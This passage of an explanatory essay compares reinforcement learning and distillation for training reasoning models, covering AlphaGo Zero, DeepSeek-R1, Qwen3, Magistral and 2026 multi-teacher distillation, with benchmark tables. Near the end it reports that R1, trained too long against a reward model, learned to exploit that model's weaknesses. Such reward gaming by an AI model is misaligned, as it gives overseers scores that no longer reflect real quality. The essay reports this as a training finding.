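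The self-taught program also learned in a different order from humans. It rediscovered several standard human corner sequences and later replaced some with previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

No language model starts from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples, but its base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text, including mathematics and code, and from some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this earlier training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

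DeepSeek left human examples out of R1-Zero's training because it worried they would cap performance, and because written solutions often omit the steps where the author checks the work or reconsiders. R1-Zero earned rewards only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly started using "wait" much more often while reconsidering a solution.

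But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model in four stages. The first stage trained the model to imitate several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and the second used reinforcement learning. The third returned to imitation and added tasks such as writing. The fourth was another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

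| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | R1 after more examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
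| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek seems wrong to describe R1's lower mathematics scores after the first examples as a partial loss of reasoning ability, which it blames on the small number of examples. R1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and the same base model scored 15.6 on AIME when R1-Zero began training. A few thousand examples had apparently taken R1 most of the way to R1-Zero's level.

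The final scores are better evidence of lasting harm. After all four stages, R1 was still 9.3 points behind R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and 4.3 points behind on science questions. It was slightly ahead on AIME and far ahead in programming and following instructions. R1 was also trained with a reward for reasoning in a single language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowered performance, so the worked examples may not have caused the lower scores.

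### Distillation or reinforcement learning for small models

DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher, training smaller models to imitate 800,000 samples, mostly reasoning that R1 had written. These models had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, while the distilled version of the same Qwen model scored 72.6 percent. In programming, they scored 40.2 and 57.2 respectively.

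None of the six distilled models matched R1's 79.8 on AIME. Their scores ranged from 28.9 for the smallest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, to 72.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a closer comparison. Its student, with 8 billion parameters, first imitated answers written by larger Qwen3 models. The developers then trained that model further in two separate runs, one with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming problems in both.

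| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | 42.0 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on every test with a tenth of the computing time. That figure almost certainly excludes the time spent training the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. The saving is largest for a company that already has a strong model and wants several small ones.

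The Qwen team also concludes from the pass@64 scores that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. Each AIME has 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one extra problem. Yue and colleagues provide stronger support. In their test, one of DeepSeek's distilled models stayed clearly ahead of the untrained version no matter how many attempts the two got.

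The 8-billion-parameter student remained below its teachers. The released versions of the two models Qwen used as teachers scored 81.4 and 85.7 on AIME 2024. The teachers' scores were less of a limit on easier skills, and a 30-billion-parameter student slightly outscored both teachers at following instructions (86.5 against 85.0 and 83.4).

Mistral got a different result. In *Magistral* (2025), a 24-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone did about as well on AIME 2024 as the same model trained to imitate a larger one (distillation). *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares the two developers' average scores. Distillation beat reinforcement learning by 13.1 points in DeepSeek's comparison (71.55 to 58.45) but by only 1.8 in Mistral's (60.71 to 58.91). The base models, teachers and reinforcement-learning recipes all differed, so it isn't possible to tell which of these made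 distillation's lead so much larger for DeepSeek. Mistral trained its best small model with both methods, using distillation first and then reinforcement learning.

Mistral also found that reinforcement learning on programming problems alone raised the 24-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME math exam by 17.5 points, to 49.7. This fits the smaller experiments in which reinforcement learning transferred well to unfamiliar problems.

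Training with a reward does not always improve small models, though. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters wrote longer answers as training went on but became repetitive, and their AIME scores hardly improved. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics worked better, reaching 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for a conventionally trained version. A model's prior knowledge seems to matter as well as its size.

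### How developers order the stages

The largest Qwen3 models had no stronger teacher from the same family, so they went through imitation and then reinforcement learning. The Qwen team kept the imitation stage short, with few worked examples and few training steps, to teach basic patterns of reasoning without limiting what the models could learn later. DeepSeek left examples out of R1-Zero because of the same concern. The Qwen3 report gives this concern as a reason for the design but does not test a longer imitation stage. After that stage, 170 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

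Later stages taught the models to answer with or without long reasoning and to handle a wider range of tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages raised the score for following instructions from 73.0 to 85.0 but lowered the scores for AIME from 83.8 to 81.4 and for programming from 68.4 to 65.7. The Qwen team suspects that broad training weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. As with R1, guidance that made the model more useful in general seems to have made it slightly worse at hard reasoning.

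In 2026 many developers added a final stage of distillation from several teachers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an early version called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. After initial imitation training, the developers train a separate specialist for each subject, mostly with rewards suited to that subject. One student then attempts problems from all the subjects, and the specialist in each problem's subject scores the attempt.

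Other reports follow much the same order. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes imitation, then reinforcement learning, then twelve specialists whose skills the developers combine in one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two specialists, one for agent tasks and one for alignment, each trained with a short imitation stage before reinforcement learning. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes merging several imitation-trained models into the student, which then learns from the specialists. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also combines many specialists, and that its student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token because scoring only the tokens the student wrote would leave out the alternatives.

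The first stage can be much larger than the few thousand examples that R1 started with. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports using 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens each, or about 60 billion tokens, in the first part of its imitation stage. NVIDIA then uses reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of distillation from specialists, whereas its previous model relied on successive reinforcement-learning stages.

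This order gets around the teacher ceiling in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero did. A reward first produces a teacher better than the current student, and the student then copies it. In AlphaGo Zero, the improvement came from search at every move, while in the 2026 models it comes from weeks or months of separate training. In both cases, trial and error has already improved the teacher, so copying it need not limit the student to the level of the original human examples.

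The method's main risk is that the student will lose some of its specialists' strengths, which Song and Zheng warn can happen even when the specialists are good. In *MOPD* (2026), which applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, the combined student matched or outscored the relevant specialist on most benchmarks. So one model can combine subjects without losing much performance, at least when the teachers and the student come from the same original model.

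A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why that condition matters. A 30-billion-parameter student learned either from a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning or from a separate 235-billion-parameter model. With the standard form of scoring, the student taught by the larger model did slightly better on some tests but much worse on others, including one where it scored 51.6 and the other student scored 65.3. A second form of scoring compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for several likely tokens at each position. With this form, the student taught by the larger model collapsed after about 18 training steps and ended with less than 1 percent on two tests where the other student scored 52 and 65 percent.

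Teachers can be too strong even in pretraining. Song and Zheng describe a study by Busbridge and colleagues in which stronger teachers improved a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made it worse. With a larger training budget, a different teacher was best.

The spread of this training order is only modest evidence that it is the best one. Developers read one another's reports. NVIDIA, for example, cites Thinking Machines' post about on-policy distillation as one source of its method. Developers also choose which results to publish, and they often leave out failed variants. The published account of an inconclusive trial of an automated researcher's method on Claude Sonnet 4 is a useful exception.

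### Where no rule can judge the result

Many tasks lack the automatic checks available in Go, mathematics and programming. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, and AlphaGo Zero could simulate any sequence of moves exactly. R1-Zero could learn without worked examples because a simple checker could grade its answer to every problem it trained on.

DeepSeek could not train R1 this way for writing or open-ended questions, so it used a reward model. It found that with too much of this training, R1 learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and therefore used that model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied mainly on examples that people had written or corrected, followed by at most a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

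People supervising a model more capable than themselves would often be in this position. In full-scale training runs, systems have gone far beyond their human examples, or done without them, when there was a rule for scoring their results. Where no such rule existed, DeepSeek went back to human examples and their limits.
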